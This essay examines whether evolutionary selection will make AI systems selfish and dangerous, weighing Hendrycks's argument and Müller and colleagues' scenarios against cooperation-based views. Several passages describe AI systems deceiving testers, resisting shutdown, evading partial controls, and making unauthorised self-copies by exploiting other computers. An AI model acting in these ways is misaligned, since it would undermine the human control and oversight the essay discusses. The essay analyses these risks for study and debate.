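# Nature "red in tooth and claw": does evolution make adaptive systems aggressive, and does the lesson apply to AI?

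## What the argument says

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs when some heritable variants leave more copies of themselves than others. It has produced both the tiger's claws and the honeybee's hive. People have asked since Darwin's day what it would do to machines. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, said in conversations recorded between 2016 and 2019 that unless people program very capable AI correctly, natural selection "will favor those systems that prioritize their own survival above all else". In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich discuss Butler's forecast and use Sutskever's remark as an epigraph, but argue that the reasoning behind such predictions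 fails.

Laid out in steps, that reasoning goes as follows.

1. Natural selection among wild organisms tends to produce selfish ones, whose behaviour raises their own fitness (the number of offspring or copies they can expect to leave) at the expense of others.
2. Selfish organisms that compete with one another tend to become aggressive: they harm or threaten their rivals.
3. AI systems will be under natural selection, because they will vary, pass on their traits and differ in how widely they spread.
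4. The selection that acts on AI systems will resemble selection in the wild closely enough to have the same results.
5. Therefore AI systems will tend to become selfish and aggressive, towards one another and towards people.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a shorter version of the argument with only two premises, that natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. The longer version is useful because one premise can be false while another is true. An animal can be selfish without fighting, so premise 1 could be true and premise 2 false. A population can also meet every textbook condition for natural selection while a breeder decides which of its members reproduce, in which case premise 3 is true but premise 4 is in doubt. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) accepts the first premise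 without reservation but still rejects the conclusion, arguing that people select AI for being useful.

All of these premises are about tendencies. One peaceful species does not refute premise 1, and one murderous species does not establish it.

### Tennyson's line and Darwin's struggle

The phrase "Nature, red in tooth and claw", a convenient label for premises 1 and 2, comes from Tennyson's *In Memoriam A. H. H.*, published anonymously in 1850, nine years before Darwin's *Origin*. The poem is an elegy for his friend Arthur Hallam. In section 56, a personified Nature says that "a thousand types are gone" (types are species) and that she cares for nothing. Tennyson then asks whether man, who trusted that God was love although "Nature, red in tooth and claw / With ravine, shriek'd against his creed", will also end as dust, or sealed in the rock like a fossil. "Ravine" is an old word for the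 seizing of prey.

Tennyson's worry in the poem was extinction, and it came from geology. Farringford's *Nature, red in tooth and claw*, an article from the poet's former home on the Isle of Wight, dates his alarm to 1837, when he encountered the ideas in Charles Lyell's *Principles of Geology*. The poem describes animals killing and species vanishing, but it contains no theory of selection, in which some variants outbreed others.

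Darwin's phrase for the pressure behind his theory, the "struggle for existence", covers far more than bloodshed. In *Struggle for Existence*, the third chapter of the *Origin*, he warns that he uses the term "in a large and metaphorical sense". It includes the dependence of one being on another, and success in leaving progeny as well as staying alive. Two dogs in a famine struggle over food in the ordinary sense and could bite each other, but the other contestants in his examples are plants. A plant at the edge of a desert struggles against the drought, though Darwin adds that it is more properly called dependent on moisture. Mistletoe seedlings crowded onto one branch struggle with each other. In a still looser sense, mistletoe struggles with other fruit-bearing plants, because it needs birds to eat its fruit and scatter its seeds.

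Darwin derives the struggle for existence from the rate at which organisms multiply. He cites the botanist Linnaeus's calculation that if an annual plant produced just two seeds, and each seedling produced two more the next year, there would be a million plants after twenty years. No country could hold all the offspring of organisms that breed at such a rate, so most must die early or fail to reproduce, whether because of members of their own species, members of another, or the physical conditions of life. Darwin expected the struggle to be hardest within a species, because its members live in the same places and need the same food. For example, he says that if a farmer sows several varieties of wheat together and resows the mixed seed each year, the varieties that best suit the soil, or are simply the most fertile, will supplant the others within a few years, without any plant attacking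 another.

Natural selection works just as well through drought resistance or a heavier crop of seed as through fighting. But Darwin also uses military language in the same chapter, such as "the great battle of life" and "the war of nature", so readers who came away with a picture of carnage got it partly from his own words.

### Predation, competition, aggression and selfishness

Tennyson's phrase now stands for at least four different things, and the argument about AI needs them apart.

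Predation is feeding rather than conflict with a rival. The songbirds that Darwin describes as "idly singing round us" live largely on insects or seeds, so they constantly destroy life.

Competition occurs when one party's use of a limited resource lowers another's success, whether or not the two ever meet. Darwin's example is locusts and grass-eating mammals. A swarm that strips a plain can starve a herd that arrives a week later.

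Aggression is behaviour that harms or threatens a rival. Male lions often kill other males' cubs, because a lioness without young cubs is more ready to mate. Hendrycks cites an estimate that these killings cause a quarter of all cub deaths.

Selfish behaviour raises the actor's fitness and lowers another's, whatever the actor intends. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of other birds, which mistake the eggs for their own and raise the young. This leaves the cuckoo free to find more food and lay more eggs. The cuckoo succeeds by deception and the lion by force, but neither needs a selfish motive. Hendrycks uses "selfish" in the same way for machines, to describe how a system's behaviour helps it spread, without implying a conscious wish.

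These categories overlap, as in the lion's infanticide, which is both aggressive and selfish. But the cuckoo example alone shows that premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, and the locust example shows that even severe competition need not involve a fight. The teeth and claws in the poem do not bear very directly on either premise, because they show how predators treat prey, while premise 2 is about how rivals treat each other.

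A fifth sense also causes trouble. The biologist Richard Dawkins made it common to call genes selfish, meaning that a gene can be understood as if it were working to perpetuate itself. This is a metaphor about genes, whereas premise 1 is a claim about whole organisms. Boudry and Friederich note that selfish genes can in some circumstances produce altruistic individuals, whose behaviour lowers their own lifetime fitness and raises another's.

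### What natural selection requires

The usual statement of when natural selection occurs comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions:

- Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Differences in fitness: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations, so that fitness runs in families.

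While these conditions hold, the population will evolve. They require no particular mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on through culture as well as genes. They also don't require scarcity. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria growing in more nutrient broth than they can use. Selection occurs as long as the strains divide at different speeds. Suppose they start in equal numbers, and one divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30. After five hours the first has doubled fifteen times and the second ten, so the faster strain outnumbers the slower by 32 to 1, although no cell has gone hungry or harmed another.

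Which traits spread depends on the environment, not on the three conditions. Lewontin illustrates this with an experiment by Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues, who put RNA molecules in a solution with the raw materials for more RNA and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which copied faster than the original in particular environments. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every 1.0 minutes, so the mutant had no advantage.

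This makes premise 3 easier to believe but premise 4 harder to support. If molecules in a flask can undergo natural selection, there is no obvious reason why software could not. But the more easily a population satisfies the conditions, the less we learn from the fact that it does. Boudry and Friederich argue that the conditions leave open where the variation comes from and what causes some variants to reproduce more than others. The cause could be a drought or a person choosing variants with desired features. To get from "AI systems are under natural selection" to "AI systems will be selfish", one has to add a claim about which traits selection favors.

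### When helping pays

A simple model supports Premise 1. In it, a helper gives up an amount c of its own fitness to raise another individual's by b. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, those who never help, whom game theorists call defectors, receive as much help as anyone but give up no fitness. They leave more offspring, and the helpers dwindle. *Direct Reciprocity on Graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2007) starts from the baseline that selection favours defectors unless there is some specific mechanism for cooperation.

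Kinship is the best-known mechanism. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in the 1960s that a gene for helping will spread if

rb > c,

where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* defines r as the probability that a gene variant drawn from the helper is identical, by descent from a common ancestor, to the one at the same place in the recipient's genome. For full siblings r is 1/2. Suppose an animal gives up one offspring (c = 1) so that its sibling can raise three more (b = 3). Then rb is 1.5, which is greater than 1, and the gene gains more copies through the sibling than it loses through the helper. The helper itself has fewer young than it would have had, so this is altruism in the strict sense. For first cousins, with r = 1/8, the same act fails the test: rb is 0.375, and the benefit would have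 to exceed eight offspring before the help paid. For strangers r is zero, and no benefit is large enough.

Strangers can still do well by helping if they are likely to meet again. Ohtsuki and Nowak compare defectors with reciprocators, who help at the first meeting and keep helping for as long as the partner does. If w is the chance of another round after each one, a pair can expect 1/(1 − w) rounds in total, and reciprocators can hold their own when

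wb > c.

Robert Trivers published a similar result in 1971 and credited it to Hamilton. Take w = 0.8 and keep b = 3 and c = 1. The left side is 2.4, comfortably more than 1, and a pair can expect five rounds. The payoffs are then:

| | Partner is a reciprocator | Partner is a defector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reciprocator gets | (b − c)/(1 − w) = 10 | −c = −1 |
| Defector gets | b = 3 | 0 |

A lone defector among reciprocators gets 3 while everyone else gets 10, so defection cannot spread. But a lone reciprocator among defectors gets −1 while everyone else gets 0. The inequality is therefore a condition for cooperation to survive once it is common, but it does not guarantee that cooperation gets started. With these numbers, reciprocators do better than defectors once they make up more than one in eight of the population. In a small population, chance can carry a rare type over this kind of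 threshold. Ohtsuki and Nowak give a condition, which this example meets, under which even a single reciprocator is more likely to take over than a mutant with no effect on fitness.

In reciprocity, unlike in Hamilton's case, the helper gets back what it gave, so it sacrifices nothing over its lifetime. Both inequalities still limit premise 1. Whether selection rewards selfishness depends on who meets whom, how often, and how closely related they are, which has to be investigated for each population.

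Hendrycks thinks the facts about AI are unfavourable, and expects competition between companies and between militaries to spread systems that deceive people and seek power. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) share his alarm in *Reply to Boudry*. Writers in a tradition that goes back to the Russian naturalist Peter Kropotkin dispute premises 1 and 2, holding that evolution has favoured cooperation far more than the tooth-and-claw picture allows. Boudry and Friederich object to premise 4. They argue that people still decide which AI systems get copied, much as breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and that a domesticated population need not turn out like a wild one.

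## The case that selection will make AI dangerous

Butler made his forecast in "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, sorted into genera and species, and cited the pocket watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. Machines could not yet breed by themselves, but people improved them because better machines were useful, and Butler thought people were making their own successors this way. He expected the successors to keep humans without cruelty, much as humans keep horses and dogs. He still recommended destroying every machine immediately, though it is hard to tell how serious he was.

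Butler's letter doesn't explain why people who saw the danger would go on building. Dan Hendrycks, of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, argues that they would because anyone who stops will lose to someone who doesn't.

### How AI systems meet the conditions for selection

Hendrycks takes Lewontin's three conditions in turn. He expects AI systems to vary because their users want different things. An army wants defence, a company wants profit, and the owner of a personal assistant wants it adapted to their own habits. He also expects many AI systems to become capable gradually, rather than one to take over overnight.

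He replaces heredity with a looser condition, "retention", which requires only that each generation resemble the one before. A developer can copy a model and adjust it. One system can imitate another or generate another's training data. Even a model trained from scratch resembles earlier ones, because developers reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. The third condition, differences in fitness, holds as long as people copy, imitate or adopt some systems more than others.

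His example of evolution outside biology is the web browser. Early browsers such as Mosaic and Netscape Navigator displayed simple static pages. Chrome offered video, tabs and pop-up blocking. Users downloaded it in large numbers, and rivals imitated it. Internet Explorer failed on more and more websites, and Microsoft released its last version in 2022, although the company had once prevented users from removing it. Its replacement, Edge, runs on the same technology as Chrome. The population of browsers changed because people kept some and dropped others, even though no browser reproduced itself.

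To show that none of this depends on biology, Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures selection, the tendency of individuals with more of the trait to leave more copies. The second measures how far copies differ from their originals. Suppose half of 100 AI agents resist being switched off, and users make three copies of each resister but only one of each other agent. The next generation has 200 agents, of which 150 resist, so the share rises from 50% to 75%. In the formula, dividing the covariance, 0.5, by the average number of copies, 2, gives the same rise of 0.25. If developers then retrain the copies and remove the trait from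 a third of the resisters, 100 of the 200 agents still resist, and the share stays at 50%.

AI systems could meet all three conditions, and selection could favour a dangerous trait, but the trait would not become more common if developers removed it as fast as it spread.

The browser example also shows why Hendrycks treats artificial selection as natural selection. People chose Chrome, but he still counts each download as propagation because Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich reject this step, but Hendrycks has another reason for it. He thinks competition leaves developers and customers with little real choice.

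### Competition between firms and armies

Hendrycks illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, that finds out how to build human-level AI before anyone else. Its researchers are trustworthy, and it sells the technology cheaply enough that nobody bothers to build a rival. The character of AI then depends on what a few people at OpenMind want. He thinks this scenario is highly improbable. A company without competitors can sell a cautious product for as long as it likes, but when there are many developers, a cautious company can lose customers to its rivals. That risk grows as the rivals get closer, so stronger competition makes selection more intense.

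Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when nobody will detect it. The two usually behave alike, but when an undetectable offence is profitable, the second agent earns more, and its design spreads because its owner grows or other firms copy it. Even if the second design spreads only 2% faster each month, it will outnumber the first by almost eleven to one after ten years, assuming the two start out equally common.

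The same pressure reduces human oversight. A company whose AI has placed advertisements successfully for a year stops giving it detailed instructions and asks it for a whole new campaign. Open-ended tasks go better if the AI has access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire, so the company hands those over too. Hendrycks expects governments to do the same, because a country that holds back will fall behind one that does not. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because each step makes sense for the firm or army that takes it. Once its rivals have taken the same step, they all have less control and none has gained an advantage.

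He cites the history of AI as evidence that this is already happening. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched over 200 million moves per second and followed explicit rules that its makers could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, and nobody could read its strategy from its code. Large language models then developed abilities that their developers had not planned or foreseen. At each stage, developers gave up some understanding of their systems in return for better performance. This history supports his claim about competition quite well, but it is weaker evidence about selfishness, because a system can be harder to understand without being more inclined to look after itself.

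### Selfishness without malice

Hendrycks gives several reasons why the way people choose AI systems would favor the spread of selfish variants. A system can spread by seeming useful as well as by being useful. Developers train AI by rewarding answers that human judges think are true, so where the judges are wrong, a system does better by giving the answer they believe. An owner is also much more likely to deactivate a system that is easy to switch off than one that has become part of the company's daily operations, so the second kind lasts longer. Influence and resources make a system better at its job, which gives its owner a reason to grant them.

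A system can do all this without understanding it, as the cuckoo does. An experiment with language models shows that selection can shape AI without anyone's knowledge. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set populations of twenty agents to work on arithmetic problems. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a profitable agent's. In one market, agents paid for every token (a chunk of text) they wrote. Over 25 rounds their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because prompts that produced short answers survived, and short answers were usually wrong. The agents never learned the rules of the market or how they had done.

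So the decline didn't require anyone to intend it, much as Hendrycks would predict. But in a second market, which fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Agents competed in both markets, and the payment rule determined whether competition made them better or worse for their customers. Hendrycks therefore has to show that real markets will be more like the first.

Hendrycks also uses the word "selfish" inconsistently. He says that when an AI automates a task and leaves a person jobless, this is often selfish behaviour, whether or not the AI intends it. That standard would also apply to a combine harvester that replaces farm workers. Elsewhere he makes a much stronger claim, that selfish AI agents "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans". Evidence that AI spreads in ways that leave people worse off doesn't establish this claim about motives. In lecture slides,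 Hendrycks (2024) went further and described some amount of misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) as "inevitable given natural selection".

### Why cooperation would not extend to people

Selection often favors helping others, so Hendrycks has to explain why it would not favor AI systems that help humans. He reviews the known ways cooperation can evolve and concludes that most of them would not lead AI systems to cooperate with humans.

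Reciprocity depends on what the other side can offer. An AI that could do everything better than people would gain little from their help, so the benefit b in the condition wb > c would be small. If helping costs it 1 and the help it gets in return is worth less than 1, the exchange isn't worthwhile however often the two sides meet. Hendrycks compares this to our relations with ravens, with which we rarely cooperate. He allows that reciprocity might work with AI systems about as capable as a human. It might also work for longer than he suggests, because a very capable AI would still need something from people as long as they owned the chips and power stations.

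Kin selection would not lead AI to help people either, because we are not its kin. Under Hamilton's condition, rb > c, selection favours helping a relative when the benefit to the relative (b), multiplied by relatedness (r), exceeds the cost to the helper (c). Between a person and a program, r is effectively zero. (Hendrycks states the condition backwards, but his conclusion still holds.) He points out that we are far more closely related to cows than to AI, and we still treat cows badly. Kin selection could even make AI more dangerous. Two copies of the same model are as alike as identical twins, so if evolved software came to favour its own kin, the copies would help one another rather than us.

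He argues that group selection, in which cooperative groups outcompete uncooperative ones, would also work against people. Humans are slower, so a group that mixed them with AI systems would lose to a group of AI systems alone, unless the humans contributed something. Selection between groups also tends to make members kind to each other and hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, are often generous to their own troop and vicious to others.

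Hendrycks doubts that we should rely on sufficiently intelligent systems discovering that harming people is wrong. He argues that this would protect us only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and an AI that knew them would act on them. A powerful AI convinced of utilitarianism, for example, might decide that it could produce more happiness by replacing humans with machines.

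He has more hope for rewards and penalties in training, for built-in constraints that work like a conscience, and for institutions in which well-behaved AI systems band together against the others. He thinks disaster can be avoided, but only through deliberate work, because the forms of cooperation that evolve on their own would mostly benefit the machines.

This makes the prediction less violent than premise 2, under which selfish competitors become aggressive towards one another. Hendrycks does at one point imagine AI systems in perpetual conflict, but his discussion of kin and groups implies that they would cooperate a good deal. Both can be true only if the systems form rival groups whose members are peaceful towards one another.

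### Breeders and ecosystems

Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, makes a narrower version of the case with the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Under this definition, a method of learning or a way of getting deployed could evolve, as well as a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They expect evolvable AI to emerge soon from work already under way.

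They think the danger depends on who controls reproduction. In their "breeder" scenario, people set the standard of success and decide which variants to copy, as a farmer does with cattle. Programmers have bred software this way since the 1960s, and the method now produces better prompts, better learning rules and systems that rewrite their own code, such as the coding agent Darwin Gödel Machine. In their "ecosystem" scenario, nobody sets the standard. Whatever copies itself, holds on to computing power or avoids deletion becomes more common, as happened among the self-copying programs of Tierra, a digital world from the early 1990s.

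Müller and colleagues regard the breeder scenario as the safer one but doubt that it will last, partly because of what AI developers breed for. A cow that gives more milk is no better at getting out of the field. An AI system that reasons better may also be better at deceiving the people who test it. In a passage that Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes in order to dispute, they warn that selecting for cognitive capacity means "closing the very gap that enables human control". (Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed us without becoming harder to control.)

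Breeders can also select only for traits they can observe. Müller and colleagues point out that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour in tests, which may never reveal a rare but catastrophic failure. If a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks, 10,000 independent trials have only about a 1% chance of revealing a failure, but the system will fail about a thousand times in a billion tasks.

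AI models may also have more than one breeder. A company may select for docility, but once it publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify the model. In the argument as Boudry quotes it, social platforms may then select for engagement or virality, and attackers for offensive capability. Müller and colleagues conclude that this resembles ecology more than animal husbandry. They come closest to Hendrycks here, since people are still choosing but, in their view, nobody is in charge.

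### Faster routes to variation

Evolution in animals has to wait for useful mutations, and animals can't genetically pass on traits they acquire during life, such as a blacksmith's muscles. But according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, Müller and colleagues describe several ways AI systems could inherit acquired traits. A system can write what it has learned into the weights its copies receive. Developers can also store a new skill in an adapter, a small add-on to a model, and move it elsewhere, or merge the weights of two models into one.

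AI could also take in whole working modules, much as bacteria pick up genes for drug resistance that a quite different lineage has already evolved. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how a language model could work out which abilities it needs to survive and replicate, then find existing code that supplies them. If an ability takes ten changes to a program, and none is useful without the other nine, random mutation will hardly ever produce it, but a system that copies the finished module gets all ten at once.

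These shortcuts speed up evolution but do not determine its direction. A breeder who wants a more honest assistant can use adapters and merges just as well as an escaped program can. The shortcuts matter to the argument because they shorten the time people would have to respond once control had failed.

### What would evolve without control

In ecosystem scenarios, Müller and colleagues expect selfish replication to produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, as it has "even in very simple systems". A cheat takes the benefits of shared work without contributing. A parasite uses another program's resources for some necessary task, such as copying. Both spread wherever they use fewer resources of their own than programs that do the work themselves, provided enough of those programs remain to exploit.

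Müller and colleagues reject the common assumption that AI becomes a threat to humanity only when it matches or exceeds human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates mammals despite their complex brains. Müller and colleagues also argue that people and AI systems depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator will "sooner or later" divert what we need to survive. This applies Darwin's argument from multiplication to software, and like Darwin's argument, it assumes that nothing else checks the growth first.

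Their main recommendation is therefore that the reproduction of AI systems must stay under absolute and complete centralised human control. They think partial control would favour the programs that can evade it. If a measure removes most self-copying programs but misses those few, they will found the next generation, much as bacteria that survive an antibiotic do. The Brighter Side of News lists some of the practical steps: human approval before a system deploys or hosts itself, records of where each adapter and merged model came from, and routine tests that put deceptive systems at a disadvantage.

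The demand for perfect control is a problem for them, because it is very hard to see how anyone could centrally control models that thousands of people have already downloaded. Partial control might still be worth having if it kept the number of self-copying programs low while defenders caught up. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators would also need a measurable way to tell when a system had become evolvable enough to need such controls.

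In April, Müller and colleagues wrote that no known AI agent could fully replicate itself. By July, they were citing experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting and had made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They note that this ability did not evolve. It still removes one obstacle to moving from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem.

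### Danger without selfishness

In their 2026 *Philosophy of Science* paper, "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous", Ramsey and Tao accept that AI which evolves could be dangerous but deny that selfishness explains the danger. Pilgrim and colleagues list them alongside Hendrycks and Müller among those who warn of uncontrolled AI evolution.

Hendrycks's own material gives some reason to take that position seriously. An AI agent that sacrificed itself for its copies would be an altruist in the strict biological sense, but it could still be extremely dangerous to people, as a soldier ant is to anything that threatens the nest. An AI that an army had bred for attack would also be dangerous but not selfish if it did exactly what its owners wanted and gained nothing by it. Showing that an evolved system will be unselfish is therefore not enough to show that it will be safe.

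All three accounts hold that AI systems can evolve in the Darwinian sense and that the outcome may be dangerous if people do not control the process, but they differ on the role of selfishness. Müller and colleagues argue that selfish behaviour is the normal result once AI systems reproduce in an open environment. Ramsey and Tao's case for danger does not depend on selfishness.

Only Hendrycks needs premise 4 to hold while people still control copying and are deciding which systems to build and buy. He has to show that competition among firms and among armies overrides people's preferences so thoroughly that the outcome resembles selection in the wild. If customers and regulators reward docile AI strongly enough, his argument loses its main support. Müller and colleagues could accept that they do and still worry about the first system to escape.

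## The case that evolution favours cooperation

Hendrycks and Müller both expect selfish behaviour to spread wherever nobody controls reproduction. Biologists in an older tradition disagree, arguing that natural selection has produced as much by joining organisms together as by making them compete. If they are right, premises 1 and 2 are doubtful even for wild animals, and the argument about AI fails at its claims about biology.

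### Gladiators and Siberian horses

The best-known book in this tradition began as a reply to Thomas Henry Huxley, the English biologist and Darwin's leading defender. In *The Struggle for Existence in Human Society*, Huxley (1888) compared the animal world to a gladiators' show in which "the strongest, the swiftest, and the cunningest live to fight another day". He thought early humans had lived the same way, in a war of each against all outside the family.

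Huxley called nature "non-moral" and thought society existed to limit the struggle for existence. He did not conclude that people ought to fight, but he doubted that the limits could hold while populations kept growing. Britain had 36 million people, grew food for less than half of them and added more than 300,000 people a year. It had to buy the rest of its food with manufactured goods, so its peaceful merchants were struggling for existence against equally peaceful merchants abroad.

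The Russian naturalist and anarchist Peter Kropotkin thought Darwin's followers exaggerated the competition within animal species. He spent five years in Siberia in the 1860s as a young army officer, with the *Origin* fresh in his mind, and looked eagerly for the bitter competition they described. In *Mutual Aid*, Kropotkin (1902) reports that he found hardly any. Instead, he saw animals struggling against the weather. Frosts and snowfalls in July and August destroyed vast numbers of insects, and heavy snow in early October could close an area as large as France and Germany to grazing animals and kill thousands of them. Where animals were plentiful, he saw them help one another. For example, tens of thousands of fallow deer gathered from a huge territory to cross the river Amur at its narrowest point before the deep snow came.

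He concluded that "struggle for existence" covers two things. Animals of one species may compete with each other for food, but they may also struggle against cold, drought and predators, and here they do better by cooperating. He thought the second kind of struggle was far more important, because animals seldom became numerous enough to run short of food. He estimated that the steppes east of Lake Baikal had enough grass for five or ten times as many horses and cattle as lived there. Snow and ice kept the animals from reaching the grass, and spring storms killed those that were weakened. If that is typical, Darwin was wrong to infer severe competition from rapid multiplication.

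In *Kropotkin Was No Crackpot* (1988), the biologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote that he thought Kropotkin's basic argument was correct. He draws on the historian Daniel Todes to show that many Russian naturalists shared Kropotkin's doubts, and suggests that each side had generalised from its surroundings. Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently, had worked in the tropics, where species are packed together, while Kropotkin had worked in one of the emptiest places on Earth.

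Still, selection within a species continues in bad weather. If a horse with a thick coat survives the winter and one with a thin coat dies, the first leaves more foals, even though the two never fought. So Kropotkin's observations count against premise 2, about aggression, much more than against premise 1. Hardship also favours cooperation only when help is effective. Horses can shelter one another from the wind, but one horse can do little about the ice over another's grass.

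### Evolution by merger

Kropotkin described animals helping each other. The American biologist Lynn Margulis argued that organisms of different kinds could also merge into one. In 1967 she proposed that mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the energy in animal and plant cells, descend from bacteria that once lived independently, and genetic evidence later confirmed this. She came to regard such mergers, which biologists call symbiogenesis, as the main source of major novelty in evolution. In *Acquiring Genomes* (2002), she and Dorion Sagan argued that new species usually arise when one organism takes in the genome of another, and that the slow accumulation of mutations matters much less.

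Merging is an appealing explanation for novelty because it combines two sets of working parts that selection has already refined in separate lineages, whereas a mutation alters an existing part and usually does nothing useful. Selection still determines whether the combination survives, so Margulis's theory is mainly about where variation comes from. Most biologists accept her account of mitochondria but reject her general claim, because closely related species typically have different versions of the same genes, rather than differing by a whole genome that one of them has absorbed.

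Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, extends Margulis's idea to computing in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He treats life as a form of computation. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the 1940s that a machine able to build copies of itself needs a set of instructions, a mechanism that carries them out and a mechanism that copies them. Cells turned out to have all three. When two self-copying things merge, the instructions have to cover both of them and how they fit together, so the result is more complex than either. Agüera y Arcas thinks repeated mergers explain why life has become more complex over time, and he supports this with experiments on self-copying code.

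On this view, people have long been merging with their technology. Billions of us could not survive without farming and industry, and crops and machines depend on us to reproduce. He sees AI, which learns from what people have written, as the next stage of this merger and as part of a larger human intelligence. Butler, by contrast, saw machines as a rival kingdom of life.

However, mutual dependence can come with very unequal terms. Cattle and humans depend on each other, and there are far more cattle than there would be without us, but few people would accept being treated as we treat cattle.

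### A market of programs

Two parties are more likely to deal on decent terms if each can refuse the other. This is the main idea behind the proposal in Miller and Drexler's *Comparative Ecology* (1988). They wanted to use evolution to produce software more competent than anything people could design directly, and asked what kind of ecosystem would be a good model for it.

A food web does little to encourage cooperation between predators and prey. A lion does not need a zebra's consent to eat it, and the zebra can only run, hide or kick. Selection therefore improves the lion's means of attack and the zebra's means of escape, and much of each side's effort goes into cancelling out the other's. In a market with secure property rights, by contrast, anyone who wants something has to offer the owner something in return.

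Suppose one program can sort a set of data using 2 units of processor time, and the result is worth 5 units to another program. Both gain at any price between 2 and 5. At a price of 3, the seller gains 1 unit and the buyer gains 2. If the buyer could seize the result without paying, it would gain all 5 and the seller would lose 2. Selection would then favour programs that steal, and eventually there would be little left worth taking.

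Miller and Drexler recommend a "direct market", in which programs would pay for processor time and storage out of their own earnings, and those that earned more could run more copies of themselves. The human economy selects software only indirectly, through the people who choose and buy it. In a direct market, trade between programs would select them, favouring those that other programs paid.

Property rights in such a market would not need police, because a computer system can encapsulate a program so that other programs can send it requests but cannot reach inside it. The companion paper, *Markets and Computation*, bases the scheme on the encapsulation and communication of information, access and resources. Roughly, a program cannot read another's data, use a service it has not been given access to, or use processor time it has not paid for.

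EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built to discover new rules of thumb, shows what can happen without such protection. It scored its rules by the value of what they discovered. One rule rose almost to the top by finding other rules' valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of discoverers. In this report's terms, that was parasitism, and it worked because nothing stopped one rule from altering another's record.

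The proposal is a good answer to the claim that competition must turn predatory, but it does not abolish competition. Huxley thought some of his merchants would starve even though none of them robbed anyone, and a program without customers would run out of processor time. A market can also reward bad work if its customers pay for the wrong thing, as happened in the simulated market where Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents for every token.

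According to *Markets and Computation*, the ultimate user pays for all the costs in this market, directly or indirectly. Even a program that sells only to other programs therefore depends on a chain of payments that ends with a person who wants something done. This protects customers, but two programs could still both profit from a deal that harms someone who has no part in it.

The bigger difficulty is that peaceful trade would evolve in such a market only as long as none of the programs that evolved there could break the rules. Any program that finds a way around encapsulation can take what the others have to buy, so its copies will spread. In experiments that Müller and colleagues cite, AI systems made unauthorised copies of themselves, which suggests that the risk is real.

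### Humans and AI as one individual

The evolutionary biologists Rainey and Hochberg argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that people and AI could come to depend on each other so closely that selection would act on the combination, as it acts on a whole animal rather than on each of its cells. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists what they regard as early signs: AI already influences which partners people meet and which jobs they get, people train the AI that then shapes their behaviour, and they increasingly rely on it to remember things and make decisions. In the combined individual, humans might supply energy and reproduction while AI handled information.

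An "evolutionary individual" in this sense is a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits. It does not need to have a single mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) leaves what would make such a composite a cognitive individual as a further question.

Close dependence alone would not be enough, because the human–AI combination would itself have to meet Lewontin's conditions. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) argues that present-day language models mostly fall short. They persist and improve through retraining, and they may change which people do well, but human–AI pairs do not produce new human–AI pairs. If AI systems began to reproduce and evolve independently, they could form partnerships with people like those between species that benefit each other. The possibility Rainey takes most seriously is that a society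 gives each child an AI system derived from the ones its parents used, with their settings and accumulated information. Even without independently evolving AI, pairs would then differ, children's pairs would resemble their parents' pairs, and some pairs would leave more descendants than others.

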